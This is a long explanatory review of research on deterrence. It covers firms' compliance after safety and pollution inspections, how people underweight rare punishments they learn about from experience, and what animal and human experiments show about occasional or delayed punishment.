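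## Do firms comply more after an inspection, and for how long?

On average, firms comply more after an inspection. Safety inspectors find far fewer violations on their second visit to an American factory than on their first, and most of the improvement seems to last for at least five years. Injuries fall too, but by less and sometimes for only a year or two. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from firms learning about the risk of punishment, because an inspection can also change a firm's equipment and its official record.

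### How a firm differs from an individual offender

A speeding offence ends with the trip, but an unguarded machine stays dangerous until someone fits a guard. The factory may then obey that rule for years without anyone thinking about inspectors again. The firm may also have broken the rule unknowingly, as many audited taxpayers do.

A firm's compliance often depends on how several people judge the risk of punishment. The factory manager reads the inspector's report, head office pays the fine, and a machine operator decides each morning whether to leave the safety guard on. If the manager quits, her successor may know about the inspection only from a file.

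Most of the research concerns the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose inspectors read a workplace's record before they visit. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues explain in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections* that firms must report when they have fixed a violation, and that those that don't are prime candidates for a follow-up visit. If inspectors find the same violation again within three years (five since 2008), they can cite it as a repeat, which may bring a higher penalty. A cited firm should therefore expect a higher risk of punishment for the same violation, even if it knew the original odds exactly.

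Another OSHA rule had the opposite effect. According to *Inside the Black Box* (Mendeloff and Gray, 2005), OSHA in the 1990s chose factories for planned visits at random within dangerous industries, but excluded those given a comprehensive inspection in the previous two years. A manager who knew this could correctly believe that another inspection was less likely after a comprehensive one, as American corporations may believe after a tax audit, although a worker's complaint could still lead to a visit.

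### Injuries after random inspections

Inspectors usually go where they expect problems, so the best evidence comes from visits assigned at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected California workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Using data from 1996 to 2006, they found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%. Levine (2012) told the US Congress that the inspected firms' costs for compensating injured workers were also 26% lower.

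A larger study used lotteries in which OSHA picked workplaces to inspect from a list of those with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Serious injuries fell by 3% at the chosen workplaces over the inspection year and the next three, or by 4% at those OSHA actually inspected. The researchers had planned this analysis in advance, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reported a 9% fall over five years, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection.

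Part of the gap may come from inspections in the comparison group. OSHA inspected about 80% of the workplaces chosen by the lottery, but also 24% of the others within three years, so the lottery raised the share inspected by only 56 percentage points. Dividing the 3% fall by 0.56 gives a fall of about 5% per inspection. The longer period and different methods may explain the rest.

Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces with injury rates just above and just below a cutoff in the same programme. Those just above it were much more likely to be inspected. An inspection lowered the rate of injuries that led to lost or restricted work by about 20% in the following calendar year, but had no detectable effect after that. Employers reported the injuries themselves and could have hidden some after an inspection. Li and Singleton found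 little sign of this, since later inspectors cited only about 0.3% of workplaces on either side of the cutoff for bad record-keeping.

### What does a penalty add?

Several older studies found that inspections reduced injuries only or mainly when they led to a penalty. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* examined 6,842 large factories. Gray and Mendeloff (2005) extended the analysis to later years in *The Declining Effects of Osha Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) studied factories in Pennsylvania in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*.

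| Study | Years | Change in injuries after an inspection with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* | 1979–1985 | −22% over the next few years |
| Gray and Mendeloff | 1979–1985 | −19% |
| Gray and Mendeloff | 1987–1991 | −11% |
| Gray and Mendeloff | 1992–1998 | −1%, could be chance |
| Haviland and colleagues | 1998–2005 | −19% to −24% a year for two years |

Haviland and colleagues found no effect from inspections without penalties, or from inspections of workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees. Gray and Mendeloff could not fully explain why the effect had shrunk by the 1990s.

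These comparisons don't show that the fine itself reduced injuries. OSHA has to fine firms for serious violations, so the fined factories are mostly ones where inspectors found serious hazards, and they had more to fix. To isolate the effect of the fine, OSHA would have to waive it at random while still requiring repairs.

The penalty studies may also overstate the effect. Near Li and Singleton's cutoff, about two thirds of the extra inspections led to a penalty. If those inspections cut injuries by 20% and the others had no effect, the average inspection would cut injuries by about 14%, which is more than either lottery estimate. Inspectors visited some factories in the older studies because a worker had complained, perhaps in an unusually bad year, so their injuries might have fallen anyway.

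### Fines that other firms hear about

Fines can change beliefs at firms that no inspector has visited. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. The effect was almost as strong on other mills as on the fined mill. An earlier version, *Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, reports that sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

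Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. A fine shows every mill in the state that the regulator is willing to punish, so a mill can raise its estimate of P(punished, if caught) even if it already knew how likely detection was. Because the other mills had no inspector's list of faults to correct, changed beliefs are a more likely explanation here than in the OSHA studies. But a state that starts fining mills may be getting stricter in other ways too, which could explain some of the fall.

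A fine that also reduces violations at other mills can look useless. Suppose mills break their limits 9% of the time, and a fine brings this down to 3% at the fined mill and 3.5% at the others. A researcher who compares the fined mill with its neighbours will find a gap of only half a percentage point.

### Warnings and second chances

Norwegian importers responded strongly to being audited but not to the threat of more audits. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes an experiment that Telle helped Norway's environmental agency run among about 2,000 firms that imported goods such as toys and electronics from Asia. Before the experiment, the agency had hardly enforced its rules on hazardous substances in these goods. It randomly assigned some firms to a visit and others to a self-audit, in which they filled in the inspector's form themselves. It also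 sent a random group a letter announcing that audits would become more frequent.

The agency found violations at 41% of firms it had not audited the year before, compared with 26% of those it had audited. An earlier visit lowered the rate by 28 percentage points and an earlier self-audit by 12. The letter did not reduce violations, which were slightly more common among firms that received it (41%) than among those that didn't (33%), though this difference could be due to chance.

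Telle suggests that the agency's use of warnings explains both results. When the agency finds a violation, it normally tells the firm to fix it and punishes only firms that fail to respond. A firm that expects a warning first has little reason to comply before it is caught. If the chance of being punished once caught is close to zero for a first violation, doubling the chance of being caught barely changes the risk of punishment. After the warning, the firm has more reason to comply because it can no longer expect another warning before punishment.

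Some of the improvement may be in what firms report rather than in what they do. Of the 534 audits, 420 were self-audits, which revealed violations at 30% of firms, while visits revealed them at 54%. A firm that has filled in the self-audit form once may have learned which answers cause trouble. Telle still found a fall of 13 points after adjusting for the type of the later audit, but this adjustment can't rule out that firms simply answered more carefully.

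### More inspections in Gujarat

If inspectors find violations but rarely punish them, more inspections could lower the perceived risk of punishment. Suppose a plant manager expects an inspection in 20% of years and thinks a detected violation has a 50% chance of leading to a penalty, so she puts the yearly risk of punishment at 10%. The regulator then doubles the inspection rate to 40%, and inspectors find violations at her plant three times without penalising it. If she started with a Beta(1,1) prior on the chance of a penalty, she should now put that chance at 20%. Her estimate of the yearly risk falls to 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%.

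For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to inspect a random group of plants more often. Inspectors found more violations, but the regulator was no more likely to penalise the plants, and their emissions changed little. Plant managers may have learned that most violations bring no penalty.

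Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak result to how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, rather than to a general lack of sanctions. When the regulator made its own choices, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In their simulations, visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The extra random visits probably went mostly to plants the regulator had less interest in punishing. This is compatible with learning, since managers at those plants would have had good reason to think they were unlikely to be punished.

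Better targeting might help in the United States as well. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they urge OSHA to choose workplaces this way. A drawback is that firms left off the list may realize they won't be inspected.

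### How quickly does the improvement fade?

*The role of inspection sequence in compliance* (Ko, Mendeloff and Gray, 2010) provides the best evidence on how quickly compliance fades after an inspection. The study analysed 549,398 OSHA inspections between 1972 and 2006. The number of violations fell by 28% to 48% from the first inspection to the second, then declined much more slowly. Violations increased with the time since the last inspection, but only by about 15% over five years. If a first inspection found ten violations and a second found six, five more years without an inspection would bring the number back up to about seven.

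The effect of an inspection fades much more slowly than the increase in perceived risk after an arrest, most of which seems to disappear within a year. Physical repairs could explain the difference. Mendeloff and colleagues describe two studies by the economist David Weil that support this explanation. Violations dropped sharply after the first inspection in woodworking, but much less in construction, where firms keep moving to new sites.

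Mendeloff and colleagues also followed individual rules for ten years after a factory seriously violated them. In planned inspections by the right kind of specialist, the typical rule had a 7.6% chance of being violated again. The rate increased during the first few years, mainly for health rules, then stayed fairly stable. Rules with higher initial penalties were violated again more often, probably because inspectors look harder for the violations they consider most serious. The study doesn't include the citation rate for the same rules at similar factories with no earlier citation, so a low rate alone doesn't show that the first citation worked.

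The effect on injuries is less consistent. It lasted one year in Li and Singleton's study and up to five years in Johnson's. Many injuries depend on how carefully people work, and that care may fade before a machine guard wears out.

Little direct evidence shows whether a clean inspection makes firms relax. The older OSHA studies found that inspections without penalties had no effect on injuries, which gives no sign that firms relaxed. But some of the factories that were not penalized had minor violations, and Telle's results combine firms that passed with firms that failed. As with clean tax audits, a fair test would compare firms that passed with uninspected firms that would have passed.

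### Changed beliefs, corrected hazards or fear of a repeat visit?

Mendeloff and Gray conclude that a penalty makes managers pay more attention to safety in general, not only to the hazards that inspectors cited. They studied factories with fewer than 250 workers. After inspections with penalties, injuries from lifting and other exertion fell by about 10% over four years, although OSHA had no specific standard for them. Injuries from getting caught in machinery, which many OSHA standards cover, did not clearly fall.

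Firms may instead have reclassified some injuries. The data covered only injuries that kept people off work, so a firm could often keep a strained back out of the data by giving the worker lighter tasks. Mendeloff and Gray could not rule this out. They also found that citing a factory for missing protective equipment reduced eye injuries by about 24% over four years, as one would expect if workers started wearing goggles.

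Fear of a repeat visit is consistent with Telle's results, but it can't easily explain why violations stay down for so long. If the higher penalty for repeat violations kept American factories complying, violations of the same rule should become more common once the repeat period ends. Violations of safety rules showed little sign of such a rise.

Corrected hazards therefore best explain the lasting fall in violations at inspected firms, though many firms probably make the corrections because of the threat of a penalty. Changed beliefs about the risk of punishment best explain why paper mills respond to fines on other mills. Few studies ask managers how likely they think an inspection or a fine is, so even simple results can be interpreted in several ways. For example, Telle could not tell whether the Norwegian importers ignored the letter because they expected a warning first, doubted that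 audits would increase, or never read it.

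## How much weight do rare detections get when risk is learned from experience?

People who learn a risk from their own experience usually act as if rare detections were even rarer than they are, while people who read the odds tend to act as if they were more common. Psychologists call the first kind of choice a decision from experience and the second a decision from description. A driver who knows the risk only from her own years of driving makes a decision from experience, while one who reads that the police catch 2% of speeding trips can make a decision from description. The Norwegian importers who ignored a letter about more frequent audits had only a description of the risk, though they may have had other reasons to ignore it.

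### Reading the odds and sampling them

In a 1979 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble is worth 3,200 pounds on average, but only 20% of people chose it. Their prospect theory explains this by assuming that people give too much weight to small probabilities, such as the 20% chance of getting nothing.

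Barron and Erev (2003) offered a scaled-down version of this choice, with payoffs of 3 and 4, and did not state the odds. Participants saw two unmarked buttons and had to press each many times to learn what it paid. This time 63% chose the gamble.

Barron and Erev's participants made many choices, while Kahneman and Tversky's made only one. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) removed this difference in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They gave each of 100 students in Israel three gambles from a set of six. Half read the odds. The others pressed the buttons as often as they liked without winning or losing anything, then made a single choice for real money.

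| Gamble | Alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
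| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

Students who sampled were more willing to risk a rare bad outcome (the first two gambles) and less willing to bet on a rare good one (the other four). The first gamble is the most like breaking a rule, because the student can either accept a small certain loss or risk a large penalty. Gambling loses slightly more on average (3.2 points versus 3), yet sampling doubled the share of students who did it. In Barron and Erev's version, where each person made 400 choices, people gambled 60% of the time.

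The average gap between the two groups was 36 percentage points, which is unusually large. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined data from many such experiments and found an average gap of 9.7 or 13.4 points, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, and close to zero on one of the measures when both were risky. The 20-point figure probably applies better to taxes, because an honest taxpayer knows what she will pay. When one option was certain, the gap was also larger for rarer outcomes.

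### Why do rare events get too little weight?

One reason people give rare outcomes little weight when learning from experience is that many never see them. In Hertwig's study, students sampled outcomes by pressing buttons, a median of 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds would suggest. Of the 25 who sampled an option with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 never saw a win.

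If the police detect 2% of offences, people who offend 50 times will be caught once on average, but 36% of them (0.98⁵⁰) will never be caught, 37% will be caught exactly once, and 26% will be caught more than once. With only 20 offences, 67% will never be caught. People who have never been caught can reasonably think the risk is low, since that is what their own experience suggests, though more experience would correct most of their estimates.

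Small samples can't be the whole explanation, though. Wulff and colleagues looked at cases where the sampled frequencies were close to the true odds, and still found a gap in five of the six problems they could examine. In Barron and Erev's experiment, someone who took the risky option in 60% of 400 rounds would have lost 32 points about 24 times, so she would have known the loss was possible.

She may, however, have thought of only a few past rounds each time she chose. If the police detect 2% of offences, someone who recalls five of her past offences at random will recall no detection 90% of the time (0.98⁵). The other 10% of the time, she will recall at least one detection in five, which makes the risk seem at least ten times as high as it is. More experience doesn't correct these errors, because she would still recall only five offences after committing 1,000.

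The same calculation comes surprisingly close to Barron and Erev's result. Five remembered rounds, each with a 10% chance of a loss, will include no loss 59% of the time, and people took the gamble 60% of the time. The match is partly luck, since remembering seven rounds would give 48%.

A third possible reason is recency, or giving more weight to the latest outcomes, which are unlikely to include a rare event. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws in half, the later half predicted 75% of final choices and the earlier half only 59%. But Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when people could decide when to stop sampling. Someone who stops as soon as one button looks better will have late draws that match her choice, even if she remembers every draw equally well. The evidence for recency is better in experiments where people choose repeatedly and every outcome counts.

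### High estimates and risky choices

People can overestimate a rare risk when asked about it and still act as if it were smaller than it is. In Barron and Yechiam (2009), *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, 24 students chose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20. After each choice, they saw the results of both options. In the last 50 rounds, they also estimated the chance of the large loss in the next round. Their average estimate was 27%, yet they took the gamble 80% of the time. At 27%, the gamble would lose 5.4 points on average, so by their own estimate the certain loss of 3 was the better choice.

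Offenders may do the same. The boys in Lochner's survey who had recently stolen a car put the risk of arrest at 45%, and it is hard to explain why they stole cars if that estimate guided their choices. But in a second experiment with 40 students, those who gave higher estimates took the gamble less often (a correlation of −0.48).

In the first experiment, students thought a large loss was less likely right after having one, as in the gambler's fallacy, but they also gambled less. In the rounds where they gave estimates, they put the chance of a large loss at 18% right after one and 28% otherwise. Across all rounds, they took the gamble 56% of the time right after a large loss and 77% of the time otherwise.

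The low estimates could partly reflect learning, because everyone saw the same sequence of outcomes and no large loss directly followed another in the last 50 rounds. The same pattern appeared, but more weakly, in the second experiment, which used fresh random draws. Students took the gamble 77% of the time after the rare outcome and 82% of the time otherwise, and their average estimates were 19% after the rare outcome and 23% otherwise. Only 11 of the 40 students both gambled less and gave lower estimates after the rare outcome, while five gambled more and gave higher estimates.

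Barron and Yechiam also asked 85 Israeli students about the suicide bombings of the previous two years. Some reported being more cautious the day after a fatal attack than after a quiet day. Others, asked about the risk instead, said another attack was less likely the day after a fatal one. In fact, attacks had been almost twice as common the day after an attack.

People who are caught may therefore see the risk as lower without becoming bolder. In Kasper and Rablen's tax game, however, both perceived risk and compliance fell after an audit. The results may differ partly because those players could read the odds on the screen, while Barron and Yechiam's students had only past outcomes to go on, so a recent loss may have influenced their choices more.

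### When one bad outcome ends the learning

The evidence so far suggests that experience makes people too bold. It can also make them too cautious, because people who stop after a bad outcome don't find out that they were unlucky. This is called the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, proposed that it could explain behaviour that others attribute to a dislike of risk or change.

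Rational learners can stop too soon in this way, as in Lochner's model. People who trust only their own record make larger errors. Suppose the risk of detection is 2%, and 1,000 people each offend until they are caught or have offended 50 times. Each takes her own detection rate as the true risk.

| What happened | People | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Caught within the first 10 offences | 183 | 10% to 100% |
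| Caught on offences 11 to 50 | 453 | 2% to 9% |
| Never caught | 364 | 0% |

Only the seven or so people caught on exactly their 50th offence get the risk right. The average estimate is about 7.5%, nearly four times the true figure, but those still offending think there is no risk. A survey that reported only the average would suggest that people exaggerate the risk. If the authorities then announced the true rate, they could worry the active offenders and reassure those who had stopped.

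Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2020) extends the theory to people who cut back on an option after a bad experience but don't stop completely. A driver who reduces her speeding from 100 trips a year to 10 after a ticket will take ten times as long to learn that tickets are rare.

The effect is weaker if people can see what would have happened to them had they broken the rule. A driver who keeps to the limit still sees faster cars get away with it, but a taxpayer who becomes honest rarely finds out whether she would have been caught if she had kept claiming her old deductions.

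### Frequent small fines or rare large ones?

If people underweight rare punishments, frequent small fines should deter more violations than rare large fines with the same expected cost. Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) tested this in four experiments with 816 students and online participants, who could repeatedly report false results to earn more money. According to Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence*, nobody checked their answers in the first stage. In the second, the experimenters checked answers at random and fined people for false ones. One group faced frequent checks with small fines, and another faced rare checks with large fines.

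Frequent small fines reduced violations more in all four experiments, especially among people who had cheated most in the first stage. They also worked better when participants knew the size of the fine in advance but not how often they would be checked. The advantage was larger when checks were rarer and disappeared when checks were moderately likely.

People would show this pattern if they relied on a few remembered cases. Suppose a person gains 1 point from each violation and breaks the rule whenever the average fine in five randomly recalled violations is less than 1 point. Each of the four policies below has an expected fine of 2 points per violation, so if she knew the odds and wanted to earn as much as possible, she would never break the rule. The figures come from this example, not from the experiments.

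| Chance of detection | Fine | How often she breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 90% |
| 10% | 20 | 59% |
| 25% | 8 | 24% |
| 50% | 4 | 19% |

Raising the chance of detection from 2% to 10% cuts violations by 31 percentage points, but raising it from 25% to 50% cuts them by only 5 points. Teodorescu and colleagues concluded that when an authority detects under 10% of violations, raising the detection rate by a few percentage points can reduce violations drastically.

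An authority with few resources can also make fines more frequent by imposing them early. Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, simulated four people who each decided 200 times whether to break a rule. A violation gained them 2 points, the fine was 3 points, and the authority could impose at most 200 fines in total. The simulated people based their choices partly on small samples of past rounds.

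When the authority fined at most one violator per round, the simulated people broke the rule 79% of the time. If all four broke it, each had a 25% chance of a fine, so the expected fine was 0.75 points, less than the gain from cheating. When the authority fined each of the first 200 violations, the rate fell to 10%. They soon learned that violations lost them points and mostly stopped, so the authority never used up its 200 fines.

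This policy requires a detection rate of at least about 30%, according to Erev and colleagues. When the authority could detect only 10% of violations and charged ten times the fine to compensate, the simulated people broke the rule 54% of the time if violators were fined early, only slightly less than the 60% when fines were spread out. This result doesn't contradict Teodorescu's finding about detection rates below 10%, because her team compared different detection rates, while the simulation compared ways of using fines at the same detection rate.

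Perry, Erev and Haruvy (2002), in *Frequent probabilistic punishment in law enforcement*, suggest a cheaper way to make enforcement frequent. Offenders would learn immediately that they had been spotted, and a "bad lottery" would then determine their punishment. Offenders would still be caught often, but the authority would not have to impose a full penalty each time.

Evidence from American mines between 2004 and 2009 also favours frequent inspections over higher penalties. *Regulation enforcement* compared the threat of higher penalties with the threat of more inspections. Mines did not become safer when penalties alone rose, but accidents fell significantly when inspections then increased too. This doesn't show that more inspections would have worked with the old, lower penalties.

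### Would large penalties be as easy to forget?

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Hertwig's students earned or lost two cents per point, so losing 32 points cost them 64 cents. They also saw each outcome at once, whereas a driver may wait weeks to find out whether a camera caught her. Most of this research uses a simplified task with two options and numbers as feedback (Olschewski et al., 2023, *The future of decisions from experience*), but many offenders have more than two options.

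People may also recall severe punishments more easily than small fines. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes a model in which an outcome leaves a stronger memory the further it is from what a person is used to. Extreme outcomes therefore affect a decision even when people consider only a tiny fraction of what could happen. Someone may forget a 64-cent loss within a few rounds but remember a night in a police cell for years. If so, she could overweight the risk of arrest even though she learned it from experience. The experiments would then underestimate how well rare, severe punishments deter people who have suffered them.

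Most offenders have only heard about rare penalties. A description can make a rare penalty seem likely at first, but this effect may fade after people escape the penalty a few times. When people know the odds and also see the outcome of each choice, they first prefer a certain loss of 1 to a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, then switch to the gamble within about five rounds.

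## What happens when punishment is occasional or delayed?

In the button experiments, each loss appeared as soon as a person pressed a button, so she always knew which choice had caused it. But a fine may arrive weeks after an offence, and most offences bring no fine. Punishment usually suppresses behaviour less when it is occasional rather than consistent, or delayed rather than immediate. Many people also fail to work out which of their actions led to a penalty.

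Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, defined punishment as making something unpleasant depend on what the learner does. Psychologists normally call it punishment only if it also makes the action less frequent. The learner doesn't need to estimate the risk. *Operant suppression of electrodermal response rate as a function of punishment schedule* describes an experiment with 20 adults on brief changes in the skin's electrical activity, which people rarely control on purpose. An unpleasant tone after every change roughly halved their frequency, while a tone after every second change had less effect.

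### Why rarely punished behaviour persists

In *Relevance to Delinquency/Deterrence of the Learning Theory Model of Punishment*, Moffitt (1982) reviewed classic animal experiments to see what juvenile courts could learn from them. In 1963, Azrin, Holz and Hake trained pigeons to peck for food, then gave them an electric shock either after every peck or only after a fixed number of pecks. The more pecks the birds could make between shocks, the more they kept pecking.

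Occasional punishment suppresses behavior less than constant punishment partly because the effect of each punishment wears off. Suppose a rat passes up its next four chances to press a lever after each shock, then starts pressing again. If every press brings a shock, the rat takes 20% of its chances. If only one press in ten does, the rat presses ten times on average for every four chances it passes up, so it takes 71% of its chances. If every press also brings food, the rat keeps getting a reason to press.

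Occasional punishment works much better if the learner can get the same reward another way. Moffitt describes an experiment in which psychiatric patients pulled a lever to earn cigarettes. They abandoned an occasionally punished lever once an unpunished one became available. The rats in *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* (2026) got a shock on every tenth press of one lever and none on another. They pressed the first lever less and strongly preferred the second when they could choose between them.

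### Recovery after punishment stops

In a 1944 experiment by the psychologist William Estes, summarised in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, animals whose responses no longer brought food stopped responding sooner if they were shocked, but responded more again when the shocks ended. Many psychologists concluded that punishment suppresses behaviour only temporarily. Azrin and Holz (1966) suggested instead that, because the shocks had come only while there was no food, the animals may have taken the end of the shocks as a sign that food was available again. Solomon (1964) noted that suppression can be temporary, partial or complete, depending on how strong the shock is.

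The frequency of punishment should also affect how quickly a learner notices that it has stopped. A single escape reveals the change if the authorities used to punish every offence, but if they used to punish one in ten, a run of 28 escapes would happen by chance about 5% of the time even if nothing had changed. Occasional punishment may therefore suppress behaviour for longer after it ends, though it may suppress it less while it lasts.

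### Getting used to occasional punishment

Early occasional punishment can make later punishment less effective. In experiments from 1966 and 1967, Banks gave some rats occasional shocks while they ran for food. When every run later brought a shock, these rats kept running longer than rats with no earlier shocks. The effect persisted despite a change of surroundings and blocks of runs without shocks.

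The simple Bayesian model predicts the opposite. Suppose two rats start with a Beta(1,9) prior and each runs 100 times, but one is shocked ten times and the other never. Their estimates of the risk of a shock are then 10% and 0.9%. If each rat is then shocked on five runs in a row, the estimates rise to 14% and 5%. The rat that was shocked earlier always has the higher estimate, so it should stop first.

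A learner who knows that conditions can change might still behave like Banks's rats. A shock after 100 safe runs is a clear sign that something has changed, but a rat that has been shocked occasionally may need several shocks in a row to notice a change. Or the rats may have got used to the shocks themselves, which psychologists call habituation.

In 1964, Brown and Wagner gave rats food on every run and a shock on a random half of the runs. According to *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?*, rats trained this way keep running longer after the food stops than rats trained only with food. An estimate of the risk of a shock can't explain this difference. A common explanation is that the rats had learned to keep going when they were afraid, because doing so had always led to food. An offender who profits from every theft and occasionally gets a mild penalty could likewise learn to keep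 stealing when afraid.

### Delay and the wrong lesson

In 1967, Camp, Raymond and Church gave rats a shock either immediately after they pressed a lever for food or up to 30 seconds later. The longer the delay, the less the rats cut back on pressing. In a review by Azrin, cited by Moffitt, delayed shocks worked as well as immediate ones for the first hour. After that, the animals that got delayed shocks largely went back to their old behaviour, while those that got immediate shocks did not. Perhaps any shock makes an animal more cautious at first, but it needs time to learn which action to avoid.

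Credit assignment means working out which earlier action caused an outcome. Moffitt gives the example of a boy who steals a car, enjoys driving it, takes it down a busy street with many police, gets caught, cooperates with the officer and is later fined. The fun came right after the theft, but the fine came closer to his choice of street and his cooperation, so he may learn to avoid busy streets and stop cooperating. He could also come to fear the street or resent the officer without changing his view of stealing.

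Delay can weaken punishment even when the learner knows what caused it. In *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, rats more often chose a lever that brought a larger reward followed by a shock when the shock came later. While they waited, they moved less than after pressing the safe lever, so they probably expected the shock. They seem to have given later shocks less weight, much as people do with distant bills.

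### Which planet brings the pirates?

In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested credit assignment in 135 Australian psychology students. The students clicked on two planets, and each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes, clicks on one planet also had a 20% chance of bringing a pirate ship, which took 20% of a player's points a few seconds later. Clicks on the other planet brought a different ship that did no harm.

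After nine more minutes, 43 students had strongly shifted to the safe planet and 92 had not. Those who had not shifted disliked losing points as much as the others did, and they valued rewards slightly less. They also knew which ship attacked, but they were much worse than the others at identifying which planet brought it. An earlier study of rats, *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, also found that animals that kept pressing a punished lever were no less afraid of shocks and no keener on food.

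*A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) then reported three experiments with 404 people. This time, players were eventually told which planet brought the pirates and had to pass a quiz on it before the last round. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 267 people from 24 countries and found almost identical results.

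| | Avoided the planet after experience alone | Avoided it only after the explanation | Largely failed to avoid it even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experiments, 2023 | 26% | 47% | 27% |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | 26% | 47% | 27% |

In a game where clicking on a planet could bring a ship that took some of the player's points, delaying the ship by up to three seconds made no clear difference. But players avoided the planet more when 40% of clicks brought a ship that took 10% of their points than when 10% of clicks brought one that took 40%, even though they lost an average of 4% per click either way. However, frequent attacks also gave players more chances to notice what caused them.

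Telling people what leads to punishment also helps them less when punishment is rare. In *Early contingency information enhances human punishment sensitivity when punishment is frequent*, 195 players of a game were told which planet was dangerous, either before or after the attacks began. Early information made players avoid that planet more when 40% of clicks on it brought an attacking ship, but had little effect when only 10% did.

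A quarter of players in Zeng's study passed the quiz and then largely ignored the answer, which is puzzling. These players described their choices as the best strategy, which suggests that they weren't clicking out of habit. They partly corrected their beliefs about the planets but didn't use them to form a new plan. The stakes may also have been too low. Only the top 10% of scorers won a £10 bonus, so a player who had already lost many points had little to gain by changing strategy. But these players kept clicking about as fast as everyone else, so they hadn't given up on the game.

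Zeng and colleagues retested 128 of the players six months later, and most behaved as they had the first time. Mrkonja and colleagues found the same three groups among 188 people, but group membership was not associated with symptoms of alcohol problems, obsessive-compulsive behaviour, depression or anxiety, so it is less clear whether the game measures a trait that matters outside the game.

### From shocks and points to fines and jail

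Of the laboratory findings, the advantage of frequent over severe punishment probably applies best to the law, since it also appeared in experiments that fined people for false reports. Strong shocks can suppress an animal's behaviour almost completely, but courts can't punish people comparably. *Virker straf på kriminelle?* (1994), a Danish article, summarises a study by Brennan and Mednick in which punished offenders reoffended less than offenders whose charges prosecutors had dropped. Harsher or longer punishments didn't reduce reoffending more than mild or short ones. Prosecutors don't drop charges at random, though, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

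The animal findings on delay apply less well to people. A rat can't connect a shock with something it did last month, but a driver can connect a late speeding ticket with the offence because the ticket states the date, place and speed. This may be why quick tickets did not clearly work better than late ones in the Czech speeding study. Moffitt suggests that a judge could make up for a delay by having a young offender describe the offence and its link to the punishment at sentencing.

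Most animal experiments also punish the same action many times within hours, while a court may punish a person once in several years. Moffitt knew of no demonstration that a single punishment suppresses an animal's behaviour, except for actions such as eating. People can learn faster because they usually know the rule beforehand. But punishment for theft is also meant to discourage other crimes, and Moffitt found no studies, in animals or people, of whether punishing one kind of act discourages others.

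### Swift and certain probation

Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) tried to make punishment quick and predictable. People on probation had regular monitoring and random drug tests. Participants who failed a test or missed an appointment could spend a few days in jail before returning to probation.

The first results favoured HOPE. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported a randomised trial of about 490 people in 2009. Within a year, police arrested 21% of the HOPE group for a new crime, compared with 47% of people on ordinary probation. Courts revoked probation for 7% of the HOPE group and 15% of the comparison group. In 2012, the US government's research agency for criminal justice published *"Swift and Certain" Sanctions in Probation Are Highly Effective*. It later added a notice to the page that the programme's official rating was "No Effects".

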